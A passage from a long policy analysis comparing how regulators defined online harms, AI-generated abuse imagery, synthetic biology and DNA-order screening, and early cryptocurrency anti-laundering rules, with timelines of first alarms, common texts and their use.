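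The foundation withdrew the listing after four days. It maintained that the picture might be illegal, but said it had weighed the context, the age of the image and how widely available it already was. This reasoning was sensible but awkward for a body that claimed legitimacy on the grounds that it only applied the law, because the 1978 offence does not mention a picture's age or availability.

The foundation later commissioned a human rights audit from Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales. The audit, published in 2014, concluded that people could challenge the foundation's decisions in court, as they could a public body's, and recommended that a retired judge hear appeals. The foundation appointed one, which helps site owners who know about a listing. Outsiders still cannot check the list, because publishing it would advertise the pages, so they cannot tell how many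 other mistakes there have been.

### From hotlines to a treaty

The first hotline for abuse images opened in the Netherlands in June 1996, and Norway, Belgium and Britain followed by the end of the year, according to INHOPE, the international association of hotlines. A British hotline could do little about a server in another country. Childnet brought European and American hotlines together in 1997, and eight European members registered INHOPE on 23 November 1999. A hotline that learns of material on a foreign server can pass the report to its counterpart there, whose staff judge it under their own law. British reports had previously gone through Interpol, a route Childnet considered very cumbersome.

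This arrangement worked wherever countries' laws overlapped, even if they were not the same, and they did overlap on photographs of real children. It worked less well where the laws differed. Akdeniz notes that in some countries merely possessing such images was not an offence, and the exact definition varied from place to place.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, set out to write a common definition and decided in February 1997 to appoint a drafting committee. It dates the negotiations from April 1997 to June 2001, and Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part. The resulting treaty, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. It also covers hacking and computer fraud.

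Article 9 of the Convention on Cybercrime (2001) defines child pornography as pornographic material that visually depicts one of three things: a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, a person who appears to be a minor doing so, or "realistic images representing a minor" doing so. The drafters required countries to accept the first, on which everyone agreed, but let them opt out of the other two and of the offence of possession. Countries can also set the age limit as low as 16 instead of 18.

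They also let countries keep laws that already worked. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, a state must check whether its existing offences cover computers and networks, and need not write new ones if they do. The convention took effect in July 2004, after the first five ratifications, and 82 countries had joined by June 2026.

Operation Starburst is a reasonable choice for the first alarm about this harm, although an American commission had noted in 1986 that paedophiles were using computer networks. Counting from July 1995, Britain had a common text after 14 months and was using it after 16. Several countries had a common text after 76 months, and the convention became binding on its first members after about nine years. Police forces cooperated from the beginning, but each applied its own country's law.

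### Illegal and harmful

Meanwhile, European officials were trying to deal with everything else people found objectionable. In April 1996 the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers meet, asked the European Commission for a summary of the problems the Internet posed. The Commission answered on 16 October with two papers. The first, *Illegal and Harmful Content on the Internet* (COM(96)487), calls it "crucial to differentiate" between illegal and harmful content.

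In 1996, the European Commission distinguished illegal internet content from harmful content. Illegal content included child pornography, racist hatred, terrorism, fraud, libel and breach of copyright. Harmful content was material that might offend people's values and feelings, and what counted as harmful depended on culture. The Commission's *Green Paper on the Protection of Minors and Human Dignity* (1996) explains why officials should keep the two problems separate. Banning something for everyone requires police and courts, while keeping it from children but available to adults requires some way of telling the two groups apart. For illegal content, the Commission proposed police cooperation and clearer rules on providers' liability, and for harmful content it proposed filters, ratings and education for parents.

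The distinction between illegal and harmful content has lasted because it is useful, but one difficulty is that countries disagree about what is illegal as well as what is harmful. The Commission's own example was an issue of a left-wing extremist magazine on a Dutch server, which German authorities had told access providers to block. Opponents of the block soon copied it to 43 websites and two newsgroups. The Commission worried about such "safe havens", but its distinction could not eliminate them.

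The Commission named harmful content as a category but left each country to define it. Within six weeks, ministers had blurred the line between harmful and illegal content. In a resolution of 28 November 1996, according to van Loon (1997), in *EU Council*, they invited member states to support codes of conduct and public reporting mechanisms for both. A hotline worker can check a photograph against the 1978 Act, but has no such test for a legal but harmful page. The European Parliament added its own terms in April 1997, and civil liberties groups in the GILC coalition objected that some, such as "deviant pornography", invited arbitrary interpretation.

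Ratings looked like a way around the problem, because governments would need to agree only on a scale and each family could choose its own threshold. PICS, a technical standard, let publishers or others attach labels to a web page. A labelling scheme called RSACi scored violence, nudity, sex and language from 0 to 4. A page with partial nudity scored 2 for nudity, and one with provocative frontal nudity scored 4. Parents could then set their limits in the browser.

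But a scale also requires judgements about what a page is for. RSACi's makers had designed it for computer games, and Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group, thought it absurd to apply the scale to novels and art galleries. Akdeniz pointed out that a site about the law on child abuse might score badly because it quoted court cases. Most publishers did not label their pages, and the scheme's successor closed in 2010.

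### "Indecent" and "patently offensive"

In the United States, Senator James Exon introduced the Communications Decency Act in February 1995, and President Clinton signed it a year later. One provision made it a crime to knowingly send an "indecent" message to anyone under 18. Another covered sending or displaying to minors anything that depicted or described sexual or excretory activities or organs in terms "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards". Publishers had a defence if they took effective steps to keep minors out, such as checking credit cards.

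The U.S. Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* on 26 June 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens found that Congress had not defined "indecent" or explained how that test related to the second one, "patently offensive". Because the law was unclear, speakers who faced prison and could not tell what was forbidden would keep quiet.

The government replied that the Court had used the words "patently offensive" in *Miller v. California* (1973), the case that defines obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Under *Miller*, material is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts in a patently offensive way sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Congress had used only part of the second condition. Stevens answered that a definition with three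 limits may be clear enough even though one of those limits alone is not.

Community standards were another problem. Because a web page is available everywhere, publishers would have had to satisfy the most easily offended community in the country. Stevens wrote that a parent who e-mailed birth control information to their 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town found it indecent, even if nobody at home did. The Act would also have suppressed much that adults had a right to read. Commercial pornography sites could check ages by credit card, but most non-commercial speakers could not afford to. Parents would also soon have filtering software.

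Two justices would have kept the law where a sender knew that every recipient was a minor. All nine let the ban on obscene messages stand, and the lower court's order had expressly left prosecutors free to pursue obscenity and child pornography. American judges thus separated the two harms much as the Commission had, keeping rules based on settled offences and rejecting those based on new descriptive terms.

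Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law for commercial websites, and the courts blocked that too. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). Texas defined that material by adapting all three *Miller* conditions to minors. The decision came 28 years after *Reno* and rested partly on a different view of how much age checks burden adults, but using a definition the courts already knew probably helped.

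### Racist material and the separate protocol

Racist propaganda was hard to fit into the Commission's two categories because it was a crime in much of Europe but largely protected speech in the United States. In January 1996 an EU advisory commission on racism called for legal measures to stop the Internet from spreading racial hatred. Many delegations drafting the Budapest Convention wanted it to criminalise racist propaganda, but others objected on grounds of free expression, and the drafters could not agree.

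Negotiators of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime moved racist and xenophobic content into a separate treaty, the First Additional Protocol, which opened for signature on 28 January 2003. It covers written material and images that advocate, promote or incite hatred, discrimination or violence against people because of their race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin, and in some circumstances their religion. The US government said it would not join the protocol because it considered the final text inconsistent with the American constitution, but it ratified the main convention in 2006.

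The protocol was not especially slow to produce. It appeared seven years after the advisory commission's call, compared with a little over six years for Article 9. But its definition did not cover the United States, where many of the servers were, so a European who wanted to publish racist material could rent space on one. If the drafters had insisted on a single text, they would have risked losing American cooperation on abuse images and hacking.

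### "Legal but harmful" in Britain

Britain returned to lawful material in April 2019, when the government published plans to regulate what it called online harms. The Online Safety Bill, which reached Parliament in March 2022, would have required the largest platforms to assess lawful content that was harmful to adults and to state how they would treat it. Ministers would later list the most important kinds in regulations. Other content would count as harmful to adults if it presented a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults in the United Kingdom.

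This definition was more careful than "indecent", but it left platforms to decide what counted as a material risk, significant harm and an appreciable number of adults. The duty did not require platforms to delete anything. Critics replied that companies facing large fines would delete lawful posts to be safe, and that ministers could add topics to the list. Supporters, including the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, argued that material about self-harm remains dangerous after a reader turns 18.

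The government dropped the duty on 28 November 2022. Platforms instead had to apply their own published rules consistently and give adults tools to screen out certain kinds of content, similar to what Ian Taylor had asked of providers in August 1996. Parliament also made one kind of harmful content illegal by creating an offence of encouraging serious self-harm. For children, the Online Safety Act 2023 kept a list of harmful content that includes pornography and material promoting suicide or eating disorders.

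The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. It requires the largest platforms to assess wider risks, such as those to children and public debate, but does not define harmful content.

| Harm | First alarm | First common text | First common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images, within Britain | July 1995 | September 1996 (14 months) | December 1996 (16 months) |
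| Child sexual abuse images, between countries | July 1995 | November 2001 (76 months) | July 2004 (107 months) |
| Racist material, between countries | January 1996 | January 2003 (84 months), without the US | March 2006 (121 months), without the US |
| Other lawful but harmful material | February 1995 | None by December 2026 | None by December 2026 |

The table dates common use of the two treaties from when they took effect, but prosecutors probably took longer to bring cases under them. The last row is slightly unfair to regulators, because some of them decided, with good reason, that they should not have a common definition of what adults may not comfortably read. Britain and Texas now enforce fairly similar rules on children's access to pornography, but they wrote them separately.

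### Pictures of children who do not exist

The definition of child sexual abuse images had seemed settled partly because nearly every image recorded the abuse of a real child. Countries could agree to ban the images without agreeing on exactly why. Their different reasons became clear when such images could be made by computer.

Britain banned pseudo-photographs of child abuse in 1994, although no child is necessarily involved in making one. Akdeniz gives two justifications for the ban. Abusers can show such pictures to other children to persuade them to take part, and defendants with real photographs could otherwise claim that they were fakes. Congress accepted similar arguments in 1996 when it banned sexually explicit images that appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck that ban down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It had earlier allowed states to ban child pornography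 because making it harmed children, but a wholly computer-made image recorded no crime and had no victim. The Court considered the risk of later misuse too indirect to justify a ban. The ruling left in place the ban on pictures altered to show an identifiable real child, which the plaintiffs had not challenged.

The two countries agreed on the word and on most cases, but they explained the harm differently. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law that relied partly on obscenity. When the United States ratified the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right to apply the two optional parts of Article 9 only as far as its constitution allowed. The reservation mattered little while convincing fakes were rare and hard to make.

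Generative AI has made synthetic child abuse images common. The Internet Watch Foundation announced in October 2026 that it had found more of them in the first six months of the year than in the whole of 2025. The Council of Europe's *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that offenders use them for grooming and blackmail, and that their number and realism make it harder for police to find real victims. This weakens the American distinction between real and synthetic images in practice, because investigators who cannot tell which images are real cannot easily look for the children in them. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the Court's result but left room for a new law if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people over real images.

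On 2 June 2026 the committees that oversee the Budapest Convention and a 2007 treaty on the sexual abuse of children met together for the first time. In the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026), they agreed that both treaties already cover AI-generated images, including images of children who do not exist, because the wording does not depend on the technology. Neither treaty needed amending, but the committees cannot withdraw countries' reservations and could only encourage governments to reconsider them. The United Nations cybercrime convention of 2024 also allows countries to exclude some virtual images. *The New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography*, by the conservative advocacy group C-Fam, attacks this as a step back from earlier international law. Regulators therefore share a definition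 of harm for images of real children, but they apply the shared treaty text differently to synthetic images.

Regulators have moved faster on fake sexual images of real people. "Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union banned the apps themselves through an amendment to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment took effect in July 2026, and the European Commission confirmed that the ban began to apply in December. The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

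The American law and the European ban respond to much the same harm, but their definitions differ on what is covered and who is responsible. The American law covers the image and holds responsible both the person who publishes it and the platform that carries it. The European ban covers the software, so a regulator can act against a supplier before anyone has reported an image. The ban started on 2 December 2026, so no decisions yet show how national authorities will distinguish a nudification app from a general image generator that someone has misused.

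## Synthetic biology since 2004

Governments have never agreed on what synthetic biology is. The name caught on in the early 2000s, when engineers moved into biology and began calling genes "parts", groups of genes "circuits" and the cell that carried them a "chassis". Keiper and Atanassova (2020) write in *Regulation of Synthetic Biology* that genetic engineers and synthetic biologists both assemble DNA modelled on existing genes and put it into a living cell. They therefore consider it too simple to say, as people often do, that genetic engineers move existing genes between organisms while synthetic biologists assemble new DNA sequences.

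Regulators have worried about two harms. Engineered organisms might damage wild species and ecosystems, a matter for the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty. Someone might also order the DNA of a dangerous germ from a company that makes DNA for customers. The first text on each took about six years to produce. DNA companies have used the one on DNA orders ever since, while the treaty's members still seem to have no definition they can apply to cases.

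### A request for caution

In May 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium controlled by a chromosome they had designed on a computer and built from synthetic DNA. News outlets declared that man had created life. President Obama asked a bioethics commission to examine the matter. It concluded that the risks were limited, that existing rules for engineered organisms were adequate, and that the scientists had not created life, since they had put their chromosome into a cell that was already alive.

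The Convention on Biological Diversity has 196 parties, including every country except the United States and the Holy See. In 2000 the parties added the Cartagena Protocol, which covers "living modified organisms", meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. An importing country must receive enough information to assess the risk before it allows such an organism into its environment. Whether the protocol applies therefore depends on how an organism was made, as with the European directives of 1990.

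In October 2010, five months after the Venter announcement, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nagoya, Japan. In what was arguably the first alarm, they asked for information about synthetic biology and advised caution over releasing synthetic life into the environment. The next year several campaign groups, including ETC Group and EcoNexus, asked the convention to treat synthetic biology as a "new and emerging issue", a formal category with its own criteria. They argued that regulation was missing or too weak, and wanted governments to ban releases and commercial approvals until somebody had examined the risks.

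The convention's scientific body decided that it had too little information to apply the criteria. The parties went ahead anyway, and in 2014 they opened an online forum, appointed an expert group, and told the experts to write an "operational definition" of synthetic biology, in practice a working definition.

### Testing the definition of 2015

In its 2015 report, the expert group built on a definition that three of the European Commission's scientific committees had proposed. The group called synthetic biology "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology". On its account, the field uses engineering as well as science so that people can understand, design and build living things more quickly and easily. The group's definition also includes the "modification of genetic materials, living organisms and biological systems".

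The first phrase requires something new but gives no way to tell how new. The second describes what genetic engineers have done since 1973. The trouble shows up as soon as anyone tries the definition on real organisms:

| Organism | Synthetic biology under the definition? | Living modified organism under the protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium with a computer-designed chromosome | Yes, on almost any reading | Yes |
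| Golden Rice, engineered to make provitamin A | Arguable | Yes |
| Crop with a small edit that could have arisen by natural mutation | Arguable | Disputed |

Some people class Golden Rice as synthetic biology because scientists redesigned part of the plant's chemistry. Work on it began in the early 1980s, so including it would make the "new dimension" forty years old and would also bring in a great many ordinary engineered crops. Excluding it would require a criterion that the definition does not provide.

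Edited crops are harder to classify. Tools such as CRISPR let scientists make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's DNA, and the result may be no different from a natural mutation. The change is clearly a "modification of genetic materials". But the protocol's definition of modern biotechnology requires techniques that overcome natural barriers and that breeders do not traditionally use, and on a strict reading some edited crops do not meet it. A government that accepted both definitions could therefore have a crop that counted as synthetic biology but was not covered by any international rule.

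A more basic gap is that the experts supplied only one of the four parts a regulator needs. They specified the thing covered, but not a harm, a threshold or a responsible party.

In December 2016 the parties met in Cancún, Mexico, and took up the experts' work in decision XIII/17 of the Convention on Biological Diversity. They did not adopt the definition. They acknowledged it as the outcome of the group's work and considered it "useful as a starting point" for scientific and technical discussion. They also noted that it was unclear whether some organisms in early research would count as living modified organisms, and that people might not even agree on whether a given result was "living". (Some laboratories are trying to build protocells, which imitate a few functions of a cell.)

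### Why the parties could not agree

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had urged one another since 2012 to take a precautionary approach to synthetic biology. That approach, and perhaps one day a ban, would apply to any product their definition of synthetic biology covered, so when they argued about the wording they were also arguing about which products governments should restrict.

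Keiper and Atanassova work for BASF, a German chemical company that also develops engineered crops. They argue that almost ten years of meetings failed to identify an organism outside the Cartagena Protocol, and that the later rounds mostly repeated or expanded the earlier ones. BASF has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and they put it a little too strongly, because by their own account the 2019 expert group found it unclear whether the Protocol covers organisms whose modification is temporary and some uses of genome editing.

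Still, several governments had received similar advice from their own experts. A panel advising the British government reported in 2012 that synthetic biology operated within existing rules for engineered organisms, but that regulators should keep monitoring it. Germany's committee on biological safety concluded in 2018 that existing rules already covered organisms given synthetic genes, or even a whole synthetic genome. An Australian review found the new techniques "not qualitatively different" from what the country already regulated.

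The campaign groups were unconvinced. Some feared that conservation projects would serve as "Trojan horses" for uses the public would like less. Others worried about livelihoods as well as wildlife. For instance, the protocol does not apply to a flavouring brewed by engineered yeast, because it contains nothing alive when it reaches a shop. Yet the flavouring could ruin farmers who grow the plant it replaces. The parties partly accepted this point. They wrote of the "organisms, components and products" of synthetic biology, and in 2016 invited governments to weigh social, cultural and ethical effects where national law allowed. These changes broadened the subject and made it harder to agree on a definition.

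Poorer countries had a different worry, because the assurance that existing rules cover synthetic biology is of little use to a government that has not yet put those rules into practice. In 2018 the parties recognised that some countries lacked the experience or resources to assess the full range of applications.

In practice the parties take such decisions by consensus, so governments content with the existing rules could and did refuse to adopt a definition. Governments dissatisfied with the rules kept the subject on the agenda. In December 2017, after governments had been discussing synthetic biology for seven years, the experts postponed analysing whether it was a "new and emerging issue" until they received guidance on how to apply the criteria.

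### Gene drives and the Yerevan conference

The parties made more progress when they dealt with a single technique, the gene drive. A gene normally has an even chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that raises this chance, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Conservationists hope to use drives against invasive species, and opponents fear that nobody could recall a drive after its release.

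Campaigners asked for a moratorium on releasing organisms with engineered gene drives. In decision 14/19 of November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity instead called on governments to consider releases, even for experiments, only after scientists had assessed the risks of the particular case and measures to limit harm were in place. Where appropriate, the affected indigenous peoples and local communities must also have given consent. The decision is not binding, and national law settles much of what "appropriate" means. But officials can apply its conditions to a gene-drive mosquito without first deciding whether the mosquito counts as synthetic biology.

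The parties agreed in 2018 that synthetic biology as a whole needed regular "horizon scanning", or reviews of new developments. They set up a process for it in 2022, and in 2024 turned to helping developing countries build expertise.

The latest conference ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. The parties adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Money dominated the talks, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long account of the key outcomes, has no heading for synthetic biology, so governments probably did not finally settle what the term means. They meet next in Quito in 2028.

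### DNA by post

Biologists can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which posts them the molecule. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and purchased DNA, without starting from live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, described the work as a warning that terrorists could do the same.

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by the US National Research Council, focused on deliberate misuse, which Asilomar's organisers had kept off their agenda. It is known as the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that reviewers should examine before scientists went ahead, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective, and recommended a national advisory board. The government created the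 National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity the same year.

The Fink committee focused on research and said little about the companies that sold DNA. In mid-2004, shortly after an early conference on synthetic biology, the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that these companies compare every order with the sequences of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law already controls, and that a clearing house investigate suspicious matches. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, count this among the first proposals to screen all orders, and it serves here as the first alarm.

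In December 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison, but it defined the virus too broadly, as anything with at least 85 per cent of its gene sequence. The harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine arguably meets that test. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could be a serious felony, and in 2006 the biosecurity board recommended repeal.

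In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a fragment of the smallpox genome, which the supplier sent to a house in London. The fragment was 78 base pairs long (a base pair is one letter of the genetic text), out of about 185,000, and could not hurt anyone. DNA suppliers still recognized the risk, and several formed a consortium that summer, partly to improve their own practice and partly to have sensible rules in place before something went wrong and Congress passed more laws like the one on smallpox.

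The biosecurity board reported in December 2006 that scientists did not agree on how to identify sequences belonging to select agents. A group from several federal agencies started work in June 2007. It chose voluntary guidance, which was easy for officials to update and needed no new regulator.

The companies finished their screening standards first, after a dispute. A group founded by German firms, the International Association Synthetic Biology, drafted a code under which software compared each order with GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert reviewed any worrying match. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a cheaper method that checked orders against a prepared list without a human expert. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was weaker than what many firms already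 did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September. The association finalised its code on 3 November. On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other firms launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a protocol much like the association's code.

Eight days later the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft guidance. The final version followed on 12 October 2010.

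### What counts as a "sequence of concern"

A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA that should make a supplier check the customer before filling the order. The customer may have a legitimate reason to order it, such as vaccine research.

In 2010 HHS defined DNA sequences of concern by the organism they came from. It used two lists that already had legal force: the select agents, and the pathogens and toxins on the Commerce Department's export control list. A sequence was of concern if its closest match in the database, which HHS called the "best match", belonged to something on those lists and to nothing else.

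If a customer orders a gene for part of the anthrax toxin, the closest match is the anthrax bacterium, which is a select agent, so the supplier has to find out who the customer is and what the gene is for. If a customer orders a gene for the basic machinery that every bacterium uses to make proteins, the supplier can ship it, because the anthrax bacterium shares that gene, in the same form, with close relatives that are not controlled.

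HHS had sensible reasons for starting with lists. Suppliers did not have to judge danger for themselves, and restricting the DNA of a germ that anyone could lawfully obtain whole made little sense. Some commenters on the draft wanted a broader definition, or a government database of dangerous sequences. HHS replied that nobody yet had objective criteria for one. A National Academies study that August had found that scientists could not predict whether a sequence would help cause disease from the sequence alone.

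But a list of organisms is a crude guide to which sequences are dangerous. Most genes in the anthrax bacterium have little to do with what makes it dangerous, while an unlisted organism may carry a dangerous gene. So officials began to consider what a sequence does. In October 2023 HHS kept the best-match rule but advised suppliers to also screen, as soon as practical, for any sequence "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", whatever organism it came from. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* describes this as a shift away from an approach based solely on taxonomy.

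The White House applied the same focus on function in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which set conditions on federal research money. The draft of April 2024 covered every sequence unique to a listed organism. After comments, the White House narrowed the final version, issued that September, to genes in listed organisms known to contribute to disease or toxicity. It also asked suppliers to try to include unlisted organisms starting in 2026.

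The phrase "known to contribute" does not specify who has to know. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* criticizes guidance for often leaving the decision to the supplier, who may break the guidelines by flagging too little or lose customers by flagging too much. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* concluded that widespread screening by function was not yet feasible, because databases that record what sequences do were scarce, small and expensive to build. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that AI-designed proteins have made every definition based on similarity to known sequences less reliable, because a new sequence can be dangerous without appearing on any list.

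### From 200 letters to 50

The length threshold also changed. The 2009 draft applied to double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long. Some commenters thought this too short and others thought it arbitrary, and HHS agreed with the second group. In the final version, HHS told suppliers to screen double-stranded orders of any length, but they still had to detect only sequences of concern at least 200 base pairs long. HHS left out short single strands, called oligonucleotides, because they are harder to turn into anything dangerous and would have been costly to check.

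Biologists can join short pieces of DNA into long ones, so the exemption became less safe as joining them became easier. In January 2018 Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome experts had thought too large to synthesize. When HHS asked for advice in 2020, most respondents wanted a limit of 40 to 50 base pairs. The 2023 guidance recommended a limit of 50, to be reached within three years, and also covered single-stranded DNA and RNA.

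Shorter stretches of DNA give the software less to compare, so more harmless orders resemble something dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* compared screening tools on test sequences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One tool flagged a piece of a virus that infects only bacteria, because a segment of 63 base pairs resembled part of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus of humans. Somebody has to check each such match, and because the price of DNA has fallen steadily while the price of experts has not, checking takes up a growing share of the cost of an order.

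### A policy with penalties

HHS could never make anyone follow its guidance, although a 2015 study found that most suppliers did. The 2024 framework set the first federal requirement. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that attested to screening their orders. But the framework rested on President Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, before NIST had produced the technical specifications that suppliers were to follow. On 5 May 2025, in an order on biological research, Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

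They took eighteen months. Almost nobody in the industry asked for less screening. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists from universities, companies and government, backed the order's call for a "commonsense approach" to screening that was comprehensive and verifiable. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asking for a law requiring screening. The manufacturers have a commercial interest in such a law, since firms that pay for screening have to compete with firms that skip it.

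The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The whole policy takes effect in October 2027.

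The most important change for the definition is that NIST will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what goes on it, so suppliers no longer need to interpret "known to contribute" for themselves.

NIST will be able to draw on *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran about 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens, their harmless relatives and common laboratory organisms through four commercial and non-profit screening tools. The tools gave compatible verdicts on whether to flag 80.5 per cent of the sequences and contradictory verdicts on only 4.4 per cent. For the rest there was too little evidence to say. Agreement was much lower, at 52.8 per cent, for sequences from the controlled pathogens and toxins, mainly because nobody knows what many of their genes do. The real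 disputes were over narrow questions, such as whether a certain gene helps the typhus bacterium cause disease, or whether a virus is high-risk because it is related to a controlled one.

The group then wrote a rubric for settling such disputes. Any member can propose a change, with citations to the scientific literature, and it passes once no serious technical objection remains. The first version cut the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 per cent for controlled viruses, but by only 10.7 per cent overall. Four tools can agree and still be wrong, and several of the people involved build the tools or work for DNA companies. Even so, their disputes were about particular genes and could be settled with evidence, an advantage the convention's experts never had.

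The American policy has large gaps. NTI, a non-profit group that campaigns on nuclear and biological security, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy does not bind private laboratories, that a later president can change it, and that NIST's duties depend on funding. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, uses a similar definition but refers to British lists and is voluntary. The European Union has been considering a proposal for binding rules since December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects screening to spread mainly because foreign suppliers want American customers, with no treaty needed.

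### Why one definition could do without the other

| Harm | First alarm | First common text | First common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to biodiversity | October 2010 | None adopted ("starting point" in December 2016, after 74 months) | None |
| Misuse of made-to-order DNA, within the United States | Mid-2004 | October 2010 (about 76 months) | By companies from 2010; by federal funders, due October 2027 |

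The 2010 guidance counts as a common text because several agencies wrote it together and took its lists from the departments of health, agriculture and commerce. On a strict reading of the yardstick, its first common use has not happened yet, because companies have done nearly all the work of applying it. The two efforts took almost the same time to produce a text, but they differ in that a DNA supplier could use the guidance right away.

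HHS could do so because the rule applies to a purchase. Neither HHS nor the supplier has to decide whether the customer is a synthetic biologist, a traditional genetic engineer or a student. HHS could base all four parts on things that already existed: an order for DNA, disease caused by a listed organism, a stretch of 200 letters, and the company that takes the order. The convention's experts, by contrast, had to define a whole field of science whose members were still deciding what belonged in it.

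Mistakes in gene screening also have milder consequences than mistakes in the convention. If a supplier flags a harmless gene, the result is a telephone call. If the parties to the convention had wrongly included a type of crop, its developers might have faced years of extra caution in dozens of countries, so negotiators had good reason to dispute the wording.

The DNA rule was surely easier to agree on partly for political reasons. A handful of firms wrote the codes, they shared a fear of clumsy legislation, and nobody had to comply. The convention needed agreement from 196 parties who already disagreed about genetic engineering. But the same parties, with the same disagreements, agreed on conditions for releasing gene drives in 2018, when the question was what a government should do about one kind of organism.

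## Cryptocurrency and money laundering since 2013

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send to one another without a bank. Bitcoin, the first, launched in 2009. A network of computers keeps a public ledger, called the blockchain, of every transfer. Anyone who knows an address's private key, a secret number, can send its coins anywhere in the world. The ledger shows addresses but no names, which makes cryptocurrency useful to people who want to launder money, meaning to hide that it came from crime.

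US health officials had made a usable rule for synthetic DNA by applying it to purchases and the companies that took the orders. Financial regulators did something similar with cryptocurrency. They agreed fairly quickly on which firms should be responsible for stopping launderers, without settling what a coin was. Governments have taken much longer to act on the agreement.

### An old definition for new money

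The US Treasury issued the first national rules. In March 2013, banks, police and other regulators were asking how the laws against money laundering applied to virtual currencies. FinCEN (2013), the Treasury bureau that administers those laws, answered by sorting people into three roles. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services and has no special duties. An exchanger trades it for ordinary money or other virtual currency as a business. An administrator issues a virtual currency as a business and can withdraw it from circulation.

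FinCEN then considered three existing legal categories and found that exchangers and administrators were generally money transmitters. That category covered anyone who accepted currency, funds "or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and passed it on. Exchangers and administrators that fit it had to register, keep records and report to the Treasury like any other money transmitter. Exchangers were not dealers in foreign exchange, because such dealers trade the currencies of two or more countries and bitcoin was not legal tender in any country. They also did not sell "prepaid access", a category for things like gift cards that covered only real money.

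FinCEN's guidance drew an imperfect line between users and money transmitters. Someone who created bitcoins on a home computer and spent them was a user, but someone who sold them for dollars was a money transmitter. FinCEN relaxed this rule in January 2014 for people who created and sold coins on their own account.

In May 2013 the US Department of Justice charged Liberty Reserve, a company in Costa Rica that ran its own virtual currency, with operating an unregistered money transmitter business and laundering more than $6 billion. Liberty Reserve asked customers for their names but did not check them, and some opened accounts as "Joe Bogus" or "Russia Hackers".

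### From a vocabulary to a standard

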